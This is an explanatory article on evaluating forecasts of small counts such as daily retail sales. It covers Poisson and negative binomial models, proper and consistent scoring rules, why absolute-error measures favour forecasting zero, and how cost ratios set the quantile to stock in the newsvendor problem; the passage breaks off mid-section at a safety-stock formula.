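# Scoring Quantile and Probabilistic Forecasts of Small Counts

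## What is a forecast of a small count, and what does it mean to score one?

A count is a whole number, zero or larger, of times something happens in a given period or place, such as units of a product sold in a day, deaths in a district in a month or earthquakes in a region in a year. A forecast of a count gives that number, or the probabilities of its possible values, in advance. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in their broad review *Forecasting*, list published forecasts of insurance claims, website visits, disease cases, banking crises, company liquidations, hospital emergency admissions and work stoppages. *Counting on count data models*, from the labour-economics institute IZA, includes doctor visits and days absent from work among its examples of counts.

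Many of these counts are small, usually 0, 1, 2 or 3, often because someone has split the data finely. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, attributes this to cheaper computing, which lets firms store and process sales in ever finer detail. An item that sells 5.32 units in an average week sells 0.76 in an average day. If its sales follow the simplest count model (the Poisson distribution, explained below), the probability of selling none is about 0.5% in a week and about 47% in a day. Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, use data on 179 items from one American supermarket over 2,192 days. Some products in such a shop sell dozens of units a day, and others go many days without a sale.

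### Three forms of forecast

A forecaster predicts tomorrow's sales of one slow-moving item in one shop, giving a probability of 0.55 to 0 units, 0.25 to 1, 0.12 to 2, 0.05 to 3 and 0.03 to 4. We call this the shop forecast. It is a predictive distribution, meaning a forecast that gives a probability to every possible count.

A point forecast is a single number, such as the mean or the median. Here the mean is 0.25 × 1 + 0.12 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.76, and the median, the middle value, is 0. A quantile forecast is also a single number, but with a level attached. "2 at level 0.9" means that sales of 2 or fewer have a probability of at least 0.9.

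The predictive distribution determines the mean and every quantile, but it can't be recovered from the mean or a single quantile alone. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, compares a product that sells one unit every 10 weeks with one that sells ten units every 100 weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, so 0.1 is an accurate point forecast for both, yet a shopkeeper would want to stock them differently. Quantiles can distinguish them. If demand has the same distribution every week, the 0.95 quantile is 1 for the first product and 0 for the second, while the 0.995 quantile is 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

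Most established methods for intermittent series, which are series with many zeros, produce only point forecasts. *fable.intermittent* (2026), which presents a software package of probabilistic alternatives, calls point forecasts insufficient for decisions. A point forecast can also be a fraction, such as 0.76 of a unit, that nobody can sell. Gael Martin, who wrote the part on counts in the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, uses "coherent" only for forecasts that respect that outcomes are whole numbers. A mean is often not coherent in this sense.

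### The staircase

Two functions describe a predictive distribution. The probability function p(k) is the probability of exactly k. The cumulative function F(k) is the probability of k or fewer, and for the shop forecast it runs 0.55, 0.80, 0.92, 0.97, 1. Drawn as a graph, the cumulative function is a staircase. It jumps at each whole number and stays flat in between (the heights below are not to scale):

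```
1.00 |                            +------
0.97 |                      +-----+
0.92 |                +-----+
0.80 |          +-----+
0.55 |    +-----+
0.00 |----+
          0     1     2     3     4
```

The quantile at level τ is the smallest count k for which F(k) ≥ τ. On the graph, it is the count at which a horizontal line drawn from the left at height τ first meets the staircase. At τ = 0.9, the line passes above the step at 0.80 and meets the riser that goes up to 0.92, so the quantile is 2.

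The quantiles of a count forecast are whole numbers, so they jump as the level rises. Here the quantile is 0 at every level up to 0.55, 2 at every level from 0.81 to 0.92, and 3 at 0.93. The 0.9 quantile is therefore 2, but the probability of selling 2 or fewer is 0.92. Because the lower quantiles of intermittent series are generally zero, studies often leave out the lower levels. For example, the comparison of forecasting methods in *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) covers only the levels 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

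### The Poisson and negative binomial distributions

Forecasters seldom write down five probabilities by hand. They usually pick a formula and fit it to past data. The standard starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate λ:

p(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

A Poisson distribution has one parameter, the rate, which equals both its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The shop forecast has a mean of 0.76 and a variance of 1.08, so no Poisson distribution can reproduce it. Statisticians call a variance larger than the mean overdispersion.

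A rival forecaster who knows only that the item sells an average of 0.76 units a day might still use a Poisson distribution with λ = 0.76. We call this forecast the Poisson rival.

| Units sold | Shop forecast | Shop, cumulative | Poisson rival | Poisson, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.355 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.135 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.034 | 0.992 |
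| 4 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.999 |

Overdispersion shows at both ends of the table. Compared with the Poisson rival, the shop forecast has more probability on zero and also more on 3 and 4, with less in the middle. The quantiles come apart accordingly:

| Level | Shop forecast | Poisson rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3 |

So two forecasts with the same mean differ at three of the four quantile levels. The Poisson forecast is higher at the median and lower in the upper tail.

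The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution. Suppose that the Poisson rate is not steady but varies from day to day, with some days busier for reasons the forecaster cannot see. If the rate follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers), the counts follow the formula that appears in *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data Using Proper Scoring Rules* (2017):

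p(k) = Γ(r + k) / (Γ(r) k!) × (1 − φ)^r φ^k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, r is a positive number and φ lies between 0 and 1. The mean is rφ/(1 − φ) and the variance is the mean divided by 1 − φ, so the variance always exceeds the mean. With r = 1.79 and φ = 0.298, the distribution has the same mean and variance as the shop forecast. The probabilities for 0 to 4 are 0.531, 0.283, 0.118, 0.044 and 0.016. The quantiles at the four levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4, the same as the shop forecast's, so the one extra parameter removes all three disagreements.

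This seems to matter fairly often with real data. *Compound Demand Distributions*, a chapter of a book on intermittent demand, reviews evidence that the Poisson fits only a minority of stocked products well, "albeit a significant minority". Berry and West warn that Poisson forecasts may get the general level of sales right but understate the uncertainty, in particular by missing infrequent extremes.

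### Why the normal distribution fails here

Much forecasting software relies on the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, which causes little error when counts are large. *Count data and intermittent demand* compares an item that sells 20 units a month with one that sells 0.2, and at 20 the normal and Poisson distributions look nearly alike. At 0.2, a normal distribution with the Poisson's mean and variance has about a third of its probability below zero, even though sales can't be negative.

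The shop item sells a little faster, but a normal distribution still describes its sales poorly. A normal distribution with mean 0.76 and variance 1.08 puts 23% of its probability on negative sales, and its 0.1 quantile is −0.57 units. It spreads the rest over values that include fractions such as 0.4 and 1.7. Because it is continuous, it gives no probability to any exact value, including zero, although the item sells nothing on 55% of days.

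Even if the forecaster rounds everything below 0.5 to zero, the probability of no sales is 40%, well below 55%, because a symmetrical curve cannot concentrate its probability at one end.

### What a score is

Suppose the item sells 4 units tomorrow. That does not show the shop forecast to be wrong, since it gave 4 a probability of 0.03, and things with a probability of 0.03 do happen. One outcome says very little about a forecast that consists of probabilities. Evaluation therefore works by averages. A score S turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and the evaluator averages that number over n occasions:

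average score = (1/n) × [S(forecast 1, outcome 1) + … + S(forecast n, outcome n)]

Squared error is the squared gap between a point forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster predicts 0.76 sales every day and actual sales over five days are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3, the squared errors are 0.58, 0.58, 0.06, 0.58 and 5.02, and their average is 1.36. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the one day with 3 sales.

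A score here is a loss, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that scores are defined both as losses and as rewards. The most influential paper on the subject, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treats a score as a reward to maximise, but most later work uses losses. With either convention, two forecasters' average scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same occasions, as Gneiting and Raftery caution. An item that hardly ever sells, for example, is easy to forecast, so a good average on it shows little skill.

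### Scores that reward honesty

A forecaster who knows how forecasts will be scored can tailor the report to the score. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the modern condition for such a score.

Write S(P, Q) for the average loss that a forecaster expects from reporting the distribution P while believing Q. The score is proper if, for every P and Q,

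S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

A score is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they really believe. It is strictly proper if any other report gives a higher expected loss.

Plausible scores can fail this. A natural idea is to charge 1 minus the probability that the forecast gave to the count that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery discuss it as the linear score. For a forecaster who believes the shop forecast:

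- reporting it honestly has an expected loss of 1 − (0.55² + 0.25² + 0.12² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.617;
- reporting "certainly 0" has an expected loss of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

The dishonest forecast scores much better, but it is worse for anyone who has to stock the shelf because it hides the 45% chance of a sale.

A subtler failure is to add the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Statisticians have used this plausible-looking score to choose between models. As Lindgren (2026) explains in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, it penalizes uncertainty twice and so rewards anyone who understates it. An honest report of the shop forecast has an expected loss of 1.08 + 1.08 = 2.16. A report of "certainly 1" has an expected loss of 1.14, even though the forecaster gives exactly 1 sale only a one-in-four chance.

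Proper scores that are not strictly proper have a different weakness, which is that they can fail to distinguish between different forecasts. The squared error of the mean is proper, but it depends on the forecast only through its mean. The shop forecast and the Poisson rival both have mean 0.76, so they receive the same squared error every day, whatever the item sells. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the count that occurred, is strictly proper and does distinguish between them. Strict propriety does not settle every ranking, though. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and nearly all real forecasters are imperfect.

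For point forecasts the matching idea is consistency. Choose a feature of the distribution, such as the mean or the quantile at level 0.9, and let t be its value. A score is consistent for that feature if, for every distribution of the outcome Y and every alternative forecast x,

expected S(t, Y) ≤ expected S(x, Y)

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Quantile loss, which weights each unit of error by τ when the outcome lies above the forecast and by 1 − τ when it lies below, is consistent for the quantile at level τ. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, therefore recommends that whoever asks for a point forecast either announce the score in advance or name the feature they want and use a score consistent for it. Suppose someone instead asks for a "best guess" and chooses the error measure afterwards. With the shop forecast,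 one honest forecaster could answer 0.76 and another 0, and the choice of measure would decide which looked better.

### Calibration and sharpness

A good predictive distribution is calibrated and sharp. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as the statistical consistency between the forecasts and the observations. If a calibrated forecaster gives zero sales a probability of 0.55 on many days, about 55% of those days should have no sales. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can measure it before observing any outcomes.

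Gneiting and colleagues argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. A forecaster who issues the shop forecast every day of the year may be calibrated if its probabilities match the item's long-run frequencies. Another forecaster, who has noticed that the item sells far better at weekends, might give zero a probability of 0.75 from Monday to Friday and 0.05 on Saturday and Sunday, which still averages 0.55 over the week. If sales follow that weekly pattern, the second forecaster is also calibrated, sharper on average, and much more useful to the shop.

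## Why do common error measures reward a forecast of zero?

Most organisations judge a forecast by comparing a single number with the outcome. Gneiting cites four surveys of businesses. In the three most recent, from 1995 to 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error (the size of the error divided by the outcome), 20% to 36% used the absolute error and at most 10% used the squared error. The best forecast depends on the measure. For the shop item, which sells about 277 units a year, the best forecast under absolute error is zero sales tomorrow.

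### The best forecast under each measure

Suppose a forecaster believes the shop forecast and must submit one number.

| Number submitted | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.76 | 1.66 |
| 0.76 (the mean) | 0.836 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.62 |

Zero has the lowest average absolute error. If the forecast rises slightly above 0, the error grows by the size of the rise on the 55% of days without a sale and shrinks by the same amount on the other 45%, so the average error grows. In general, moving the forecast towards the side with more than half of the probability reduces the average error until the forecast reaches the median. The number of sales on good days makes no difference. If the 3% of days with 4 sales brought 400 sales instead, the mean would be 12.64, but the best forecast under absolute error would still be 0.

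Squared error works differently:

expected squared error = variance + (forecast − mean)²

The expected squared error of any forecast for the shop item is the variance, 1.08, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, 0.76. For a forecast of zero, this is 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, argued that almost all known measures rank forecasters wrongly on series with many zeros, and proposed comparing forecasts with the mean of the underlying process instead of with each day's demand. Nobody knows that mean for a real product, but the formula shows that average squared error gives the same ranking in the long run without it.

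For a Poisson distribution, the probability of zero is e^(−λ), which is at least one half when the mean λ is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Below that threshold the median is 0, even if the item sells steadily. The competing Poisson forecast has a mean of 0.76, just above the threshold, so its median is 1.

Real products can also have a median of 0. One pasta item in the supermarket data of Berry and West sold 0.9 units a day on average but nothing on 52.3% of days. Minimizing absolute error can understate average sales even when the median is above 0. Another item averaged 3.2 units a day with a median of 2, so a forecaster who minimized absolute error would understate its average sales by more than a third.

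Two popular variants inherit the behaviour because they only rescale the absolute error:

- The weighted absolute percentage error (wMAPE or WAPE) divides the sum of absolute errors by the sum of the outcomes. In the long run, forecasting zero every day for the shop item gives 100%, and forecasting the mean gives 110%.
- The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average absolute error by the average error, on past data, of a naive forecast that repeats the previous value. If the shop's sales are independent from day to day, the divisor is 1.02. Zero then has a MASE of 0.74 and the mean has 0.82.

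Hyndman and Koehler proposed the MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and called it the best available measure, partly because percentage errors become infinite when the outcome is zero. The MASE avoids that problem, but the forecast that scores best under it is still the median.

Forecasters can easily pair a measure with the wrong forecast. According to AWS documentation, the forecasting service Amazon Forecast used to compute its weighted percentage error from the median forecast and later switched to the mean. For the shop item, that switch would raise the reported error from 100% to 110% with no change in the underlying distribution.

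### Percentage errors

The ordinary absolute percentage error is undefined on a day with no sales because it divides by the outcome. One fix is to leave out the days with no sales. For the shop item, this discards 55% of the data and leaves days with average sales of 1.69 units. The forecast with the lowest expected error on the remaining days is 1, with an error of 26%, compared with 51% for a forecast of 1.69.

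Percentage error favours low forecasts because a forecast that is too low can be at most 100% wrong, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under this measure is what he calls the median of order −1, which is found by dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome, rescaling, and taking the median of the result. For the shop item, this puts 75% of the weight on a single sale. Gneiting concludes that the measure tends to support "severe underforecasts". *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with a skewed continuous distribution whose mean is 2, where the best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.68 under absolute error and 0.69 under percentage error.

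Leaving out the zeros also has an odd effect when counts are very small. The forecast of 1 is too low for the days the measure covers but too high for the item as a whole, whose mean is 0.76. Berry and West mention another fix, adding a penalty on zero days that grows with the forecast. If the penalty equals the forecast, zero again scores best for the shop item, at 0.45 against 0.67 for a forecast of 1.

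The symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) divides the absolute error by the average of forecast and outcome. On a day without sales, every positive forecast gets the maximum error of 200%, whether it was 0.01 or 10. For the shop item, forecasting zero has an expected error of 90% (counting a correct zero as no error), while any positive forecast has an expected error of at least 110%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that the measure in effect requires a method that predicts actual zeros.

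### Kolassa's case

Much of the current debate about retail counts starts from Kolassa's 2016 paper, which describes the absolute error (MAD, for mean absolute deviation), the MASE and the wMAPE as "inherently unsuitable for count data". As explained above, daily sales of a slow item are skewed, so a method tuned to minimize any of these measures will be biased low. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016), a talk on the same work, illustrates this with three Poisson series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The forecast that minimizes absolute error is 0 for all three, although the third item sells twelve times as much as the first on average.

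Kolassa's second objection also applies to squared error. A Poisson and a negative binomial distribution can both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0, so neither absolute nor squared error distinguishes them. Yet the probability of more than 3 sales is 0.026 under the negative binomial, about 34 times the 0.00078 under the Poisson.

Kolassa compared three kinds of predictive distribution on daily sales at two European retailers, using 1,000 series from each and forecasting up to 100 days ahead. The three were the past distribution of sales on the same weekday, a Poisson regression and a negative binomial regression. Both regressions included price, trend, weekday and Christmas. The Poisson regression was clearly poorly calibrated because it did not account for the overdispersion, while the weekday history was about as well calibrated as the negative binomial regression. All three gave too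 little probability to high sales.

These data support forecasting whole distributions and not assuming that they are Poisson. They don't test the claim about absolute error, which follows from the shape of the distribution and so needs no retail data.

### A forecast needs a target

Gneiting goes further than Kolassa and blames the request for "a forecast" that names neither a feature of the predictive distribution nor a score. To show what can go wrong, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Like small counts, these values are skewed, with many small ones and a few large ones. The simulation compared a statistician who knew the data-generating process and always gave the true mean, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05.

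| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (1 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, scores better than the statistician on two of the three measures. The optimist scores best on a fourth measure, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome.

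The statistician loses only because nobody specified which number to report. A statistician who knows in advance that forecasts will be ranked by absolute error can submit the median, which here is 0.455 times the mean, and score 0.86, better than everyone else. If the measure is percentage error, the statistician should submit a number as close to zero as possible. Gneiting uses one ten-billionth, which scores 1.00. That forecast wins easily but is useless, which is a good reason not to choose percentage error.

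Announcing a score therefore amounts to naming the feature for which it is consistent. Gneiting accepts the use of several measures at once if they are all consistent for the same feature. A competition that uses both absolute and squared error should let entrants submit two numbers. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives a small demonstration with synthetic data, in which absolute error ranked the forecasters correctly once it was applied to their medians instead of their means, for which it is not consistent.

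### Scores for the mean when almost every count is zero

If a planner wants the mean, squared error is only one of many consistent scores. Under mild conditions, Gneiting reports, they all have the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the forecast, y the outcome, φ a convex function (one that curves upwards) and φ′ its slope. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome changes no ranking. Taking φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Taking φ(x) = x log x − x and dropping the part that depends only on y gives the Poisson score:

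S(x, y) = x − y log x

A forecaster who believes the shop forecast expects a Poisson score of 0.969 from forecasting the mean of 0.76, 1.00 from forecasting 1 and 1.85 from forecasting 0.1. A forecast of 0 has the lowest expected absolute error, but it is the worst possible forecast under the Poisson score because its score is infinite if any units sell.

The Poisson score is much more sensitive than squared error to errors near zero. Suppose one item has a true mean of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.01, and another has a true mean of 0.76 and a forecast of 0.67. Both forecasts are 0.09 too low, so squared error penalizes them equally, while the Poisson score penalizes the first about 24 times as heavily. This makes the Poisson score suitable for rare events, where the difference between one in ten and one in a hundred matters a great deal.

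*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) compares five models that forecast the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy over the next seven days. Each model made nearly 50 million forecasts, one for each of 8,993 grid cells on each of 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020. The observed counts add up to only 1,834, even though most earthquakes are counted seven times because the seven-day windows overlap. Under absolute error, a forecast of zero everywhere would be very hard to beat.

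The five models were three individual ones, which the study labels LM, FCM and LG, and two weighted averages of these, SMA and LRWA. The two scores below are both consistent for the mean:

| Model | Poisson score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA (average) | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA (average) | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

The two scores rank different models first. Brehmer and colleagues explain this by writing each score as a sum over decision thresholds. For example, an evacuation is worthwhile once the expected number of earthquakes exceeds θ, the cost of evacuating divided by the benefit per earthquake. Squared error gives every θ the same weight, whereas the Poisson score weights it by 1/θ, which emphasizes small thresholds. Real decisions about damaging earthquakes have very small thresholds, so they consider the Poisson score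 more relevant. I would not make much of the winner, though, because the gap between LRWA and LM on the Poisson score was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and each of the five models was best at some range of thresholds.

The study's other findings explain the ranking. LM generally issued the highest forecasts, so it scored worst in quiet weeks and often best in weeks with earthquakes. Its forecasts were also well calibrated, while those from FCM, LG and SMA often were not. Brehmer and colleagues note that their results concern only forecasts of the mean, and that the Poisson score does not assume that earthquakes follow a Poisson distribution.

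Other fields have made similar choices. *Understanding When Poisson Log-Normal Models Outperform Penalized Poisson Regression for Microbiome Count Data* (2026) compares models of bacterial counts by Poisson deviance because the true mean minimizes it. This deviance ranks forecasts exactly as the Poisson score does. The M5 competition, a large retail sales forecasting contest, scored point forecasts with a scaled form of squared error (RMSSE), according to *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022).

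### When zero is the right answer

Absolute error is easier to interpret than squared error and depends less on a few days with high sales. An average absolute error of 0.76 means that the forecast misses by 0.76 units per day on average, whereas squared error is in squared units. If a forecaster always submits 0.76 for the shop item, the 3% of days with 4 sales contribute 29% of the expected squared error.

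A median of zero can also be what a decision needs. A stallholder who loses as much on an unsold unit as on a missed sale should leave this item at home. (If a missed sale costs more, the best stock is a higher quantile.)

A daily forecast of zero causes trouble when someone reuses it for another purpose, such as a weekly total. Seven of these forecasts add up to zero, but the item sells 5.32 units in an average week, and the median for the week is 5 if the days are independent. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* stresses that means always add up and medians of skewed counts usually don't.

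*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical comparison in which the choice of measure changed the average ranks of forecasting methods only slightly. That is plausible when outcomes are roughly symmetrical, because the mean and the median are then nearly equal.

It does not hold for series that are mostly zeros. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3, a large pre-trained forecasting model from Google, on simulated demand that was zero in about 70% of periods and averaged 5 units in the rest. Its standard point forecast is its median. The ranges below cover four lengths of history:

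| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Mean of past demand | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

Always forecasting zero had the lowest MASE at every length, ahead of TimesFM-3. Replacing the model's median with the mean of its quantiles made its MASE much worse and its RMSSE better, although the predictive distribution did not change. Ebrahim and colleagues calculate that the median forecasts would cause persistent stock-outs.

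Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found a related conflict with real spare parts. They ranked 38 forecasting methods by a variant of MASE and by the share of 20,330 customer orders each would have completely filled under the same stocking rule. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. The methods with the lowest errors had neutral or negative bias, while those that over-predicted during quiet periods kept more parts on the shelf. The result shows that a low absolute error is poor evidence of good service, but not that over-prediction is good business, because the share of filled orders ignores the cost of excess stock.

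Kolassa recommends reporting the bias alongside any absolute error. For the shop item, a forecast of zero has a lower absolute error than a forecast of the mean (0.76 against 0.836), but its bias is −0.76 units a day, so it misses all of the item's average sales.

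## Which quantile should a decision-maker ask for when the two errors cost different amounts?

The stallholder in the previous section should leave the slow item at home because a missed sale and an unsold unit cost the same. Usually the two costs differ. Suppose the shop item costs 1 to make, sells for 10 and is worthless by evening, so a missed sale loses 9 and an unsold unit loses 1. Choosing how many units to prepare is known in operations research as the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many will sell. The best number to prepare is a quantile of the predictive distribution, and the two costs determine its level.

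### One unit at a time

Let b be the cost of being one unit short, h the cost of having one unit too many, and Y the demand. The shop has decided to prepare k − 1 units and is considering one more, the kth. If demand reaches k, the extra unit saves b. If it doesn't, the unit goes to waste and costs h. Preparing it lowers the average cost if

b × P(Y ≥ k) > h × P(Y ≤ k − 1)

(If the two sides are equal, the unit makes no difference on average.) The probability on the right is F(k − 1) and the one on the left is 1 − F(k − 1), so the condition becomes

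F(k − 1) < b / (b + h)

For the shop item b / (b + h) is 9/10, and the sums are short:

| Unit | Chance it sells | Average saving | Average waste | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.45 | 4.05 | 0.55 | 3.50 |
| 2nd | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.92 | −0.20 |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.97 | −0.70 |

The shop should prepare 2. It can stop at the first unit that loses money, because each further unit is less likely to sell than the one before. The best number is therefore the smallest k for which F(k) ≥ b / (b + h), which is the definition of the quantile at level

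τ = b / (b + h)

Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, derive the same rule by showing that the change in average cost from stocking one more unit never falls as the stock grows.

The forecast has to be of demand, including purchases customers would have made if the shelf had not been empty. Sales records leave out those purchases, so quantiles fitted to the records of a shop that often runs out will be too low.

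### What each choice costs

Adding up the two kinds of loss gives the average daily cost of every possible decision:

| Units prepared | Average shortage cost | Average surplus cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.84 | 0 | 6.84 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.55 | 3.34 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 2.27 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

A shop that acts on the median prepares nothing and pays almost three times as much as it needs to. If it rounds the mean, 0.76, to 1, it pays 43% more than it would with the best choice.

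If the costs are reversed, so that a missed sale costs 1 and an unsold unit costs 9, the quantile level is 0.1 and the best number of units to prepare is 0. Preparing none costs 0.76 a day, compared with 5.26 for preparing one.

Quantile loss is this cost on a different scale. The cost of preparing x units when demand is y is b for each unit of shortage plus h for each unit of surplus. Dividing by b + h leaves τ for each unit of shortage and 1 − τ for each unit of surplus, which is the quantile loss at level τ. The shop's average quantile losses at level 0.9 are therefore 0.684, 0.334, 0.234, 0.254 and 0.324, a tenth of the totals in the table. Ranking forecasters by quantile loss at this level gives the same order as ranking them by how much money the shop would lose by following their forecasts.

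### How well the costs must be known

Few planners know b and h exactly. In *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010) write about engineers who estimate quantities such as the reliability of a component. When the decision-maker has not stated the costs, or the costs are hard to evaluate, they suggest a stand-in that shares the main features of the real costs, such as a separate cost per unit for errors in each direction.

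With small counts, a rough stand-in is often good enough. Only the ratio of b to h matters, and each whole number is the best choice over a wide range of ratios:

| Units prepared | Best when a shortage costs this many times a surplus |
|---|---|
| 0 | less than 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 to 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 to 32 |
| 4 | more than 32 |

The quantile is 2 at every level between 0.80 and 0.92, so 2 is the best choice for any cost ratio between 0.80/0.20 = 4 and 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. A shopkeeper who can say only that a missed sale is five to ten times worse than an unsold unit therefore has enough information to choose 2.

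Misjudging the ratio more badly can still be cheap. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives a formula for the extra cost of a wrong order: b + h times the area between the cumulative function and the level τ, from the best order to the chosen one. For whole numbers, the area is a sum of gaps. If the shop prepares 4 units instead of 2, the extra cost is

10 × [(0.92 − 0.90) + (0.97 − 0.90)] = 0.90

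If it prepares 0 instead of 2, the extra cost is

10 × [(0.90 − 0.55) + (0.90 − 0.80)] = 4.50

Ordering two units more than the best order adds a fifth as much to the expected cost as ordering two fewer, because the cumulative function is close to 0.9 above the best order and far from it below. If a unit short actually costs 9 times as much as a unit left over, a planner who believes the ratio is 15 prepares 3 units, and the expected cost is 9% above the minimum. A planner who believes it is 3 prepares 1 unit, which raises the expected cost to 43% above the minimum.

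Even a poor distribution can lead to the right decision. For any cost ratio between about 4.7 and 11.5, the best choice is 2 under both the shop forecast and the rival Poisson forecast. At 19 to 1, the best choice is still 2 under the Poisson forecast but 3 under the shop forecast. If the shop forecast is right, choosing 2 at that ratio costs 3.44 a day, while choosing 3 costs 2.84.

This tolerance shrinks as counts grow, because the steps in the cumulative distribution get smaller. For a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, the best number at 9 to 1 is 26, which is best only for ratios between about 7.9 and 11.8. Being off by one also matters less relative to a larger count.

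Costs may also differ between products and change over time. In *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020), Wick, Kerzel and colleagues, most of whom work for the retail software company Blue Yonder, therefore recommend predicting many quantiles. A retailer can then simulate how stock-outs and waste change with the quantile level before choosing one.

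### When the mean is good enough

The table below compares the best choice with the rounded mean (1 unit) at several cost ratios. The smaller cost is always 1.

| Shortage : surplus | Level | Best number | Its average cost | Average cost of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.76 | 5.26 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 2.34 | 3.34 |
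| 19 : 1 | 0.95 | 3 | 2.84 | 6.44 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 4 | 3.24 | 31.24 |

Using the quantile instead of the mean saves little when the two errors cost nearly the same, and nothing when the cost ratio is between 1.2 and 4. It saves a lot when either error costs at least ten times as much as the other. Spare parts for a machine whose failure would stop a factory, or drugs for an emergency, plausibly belong in the bottom rows.

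The best stock level also depends on the spread of demand. If an item sells 0.05 units a day on average and follows a Poisson distribution, it sells nothing on 95% of days, so the 0.9 quantile and the rounded mean are both 0. Keeping a unit in stock is justified only if a missed sale costs more than about 19.5 times as much as an unsold unit.

### Adding a margin to the mean

Many planners handle unequal costs by forecasting the mean and adding a safety margin, which in the simplest version is the same number of units for every item. A margin of 1.24 would raise the shop item's forecast from 0.76 to 2, the correct 0.9 quantile. The same margin would give 21 for the item that sells 20 a day, whose 0.9 quantile is 26, and would keep one unit in stock for the item that sells 0.05 a day, whose 0.9 quantile is 0.

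A better version lets the margin grow with the uncertainty:

stock = mean + z × standard deviation

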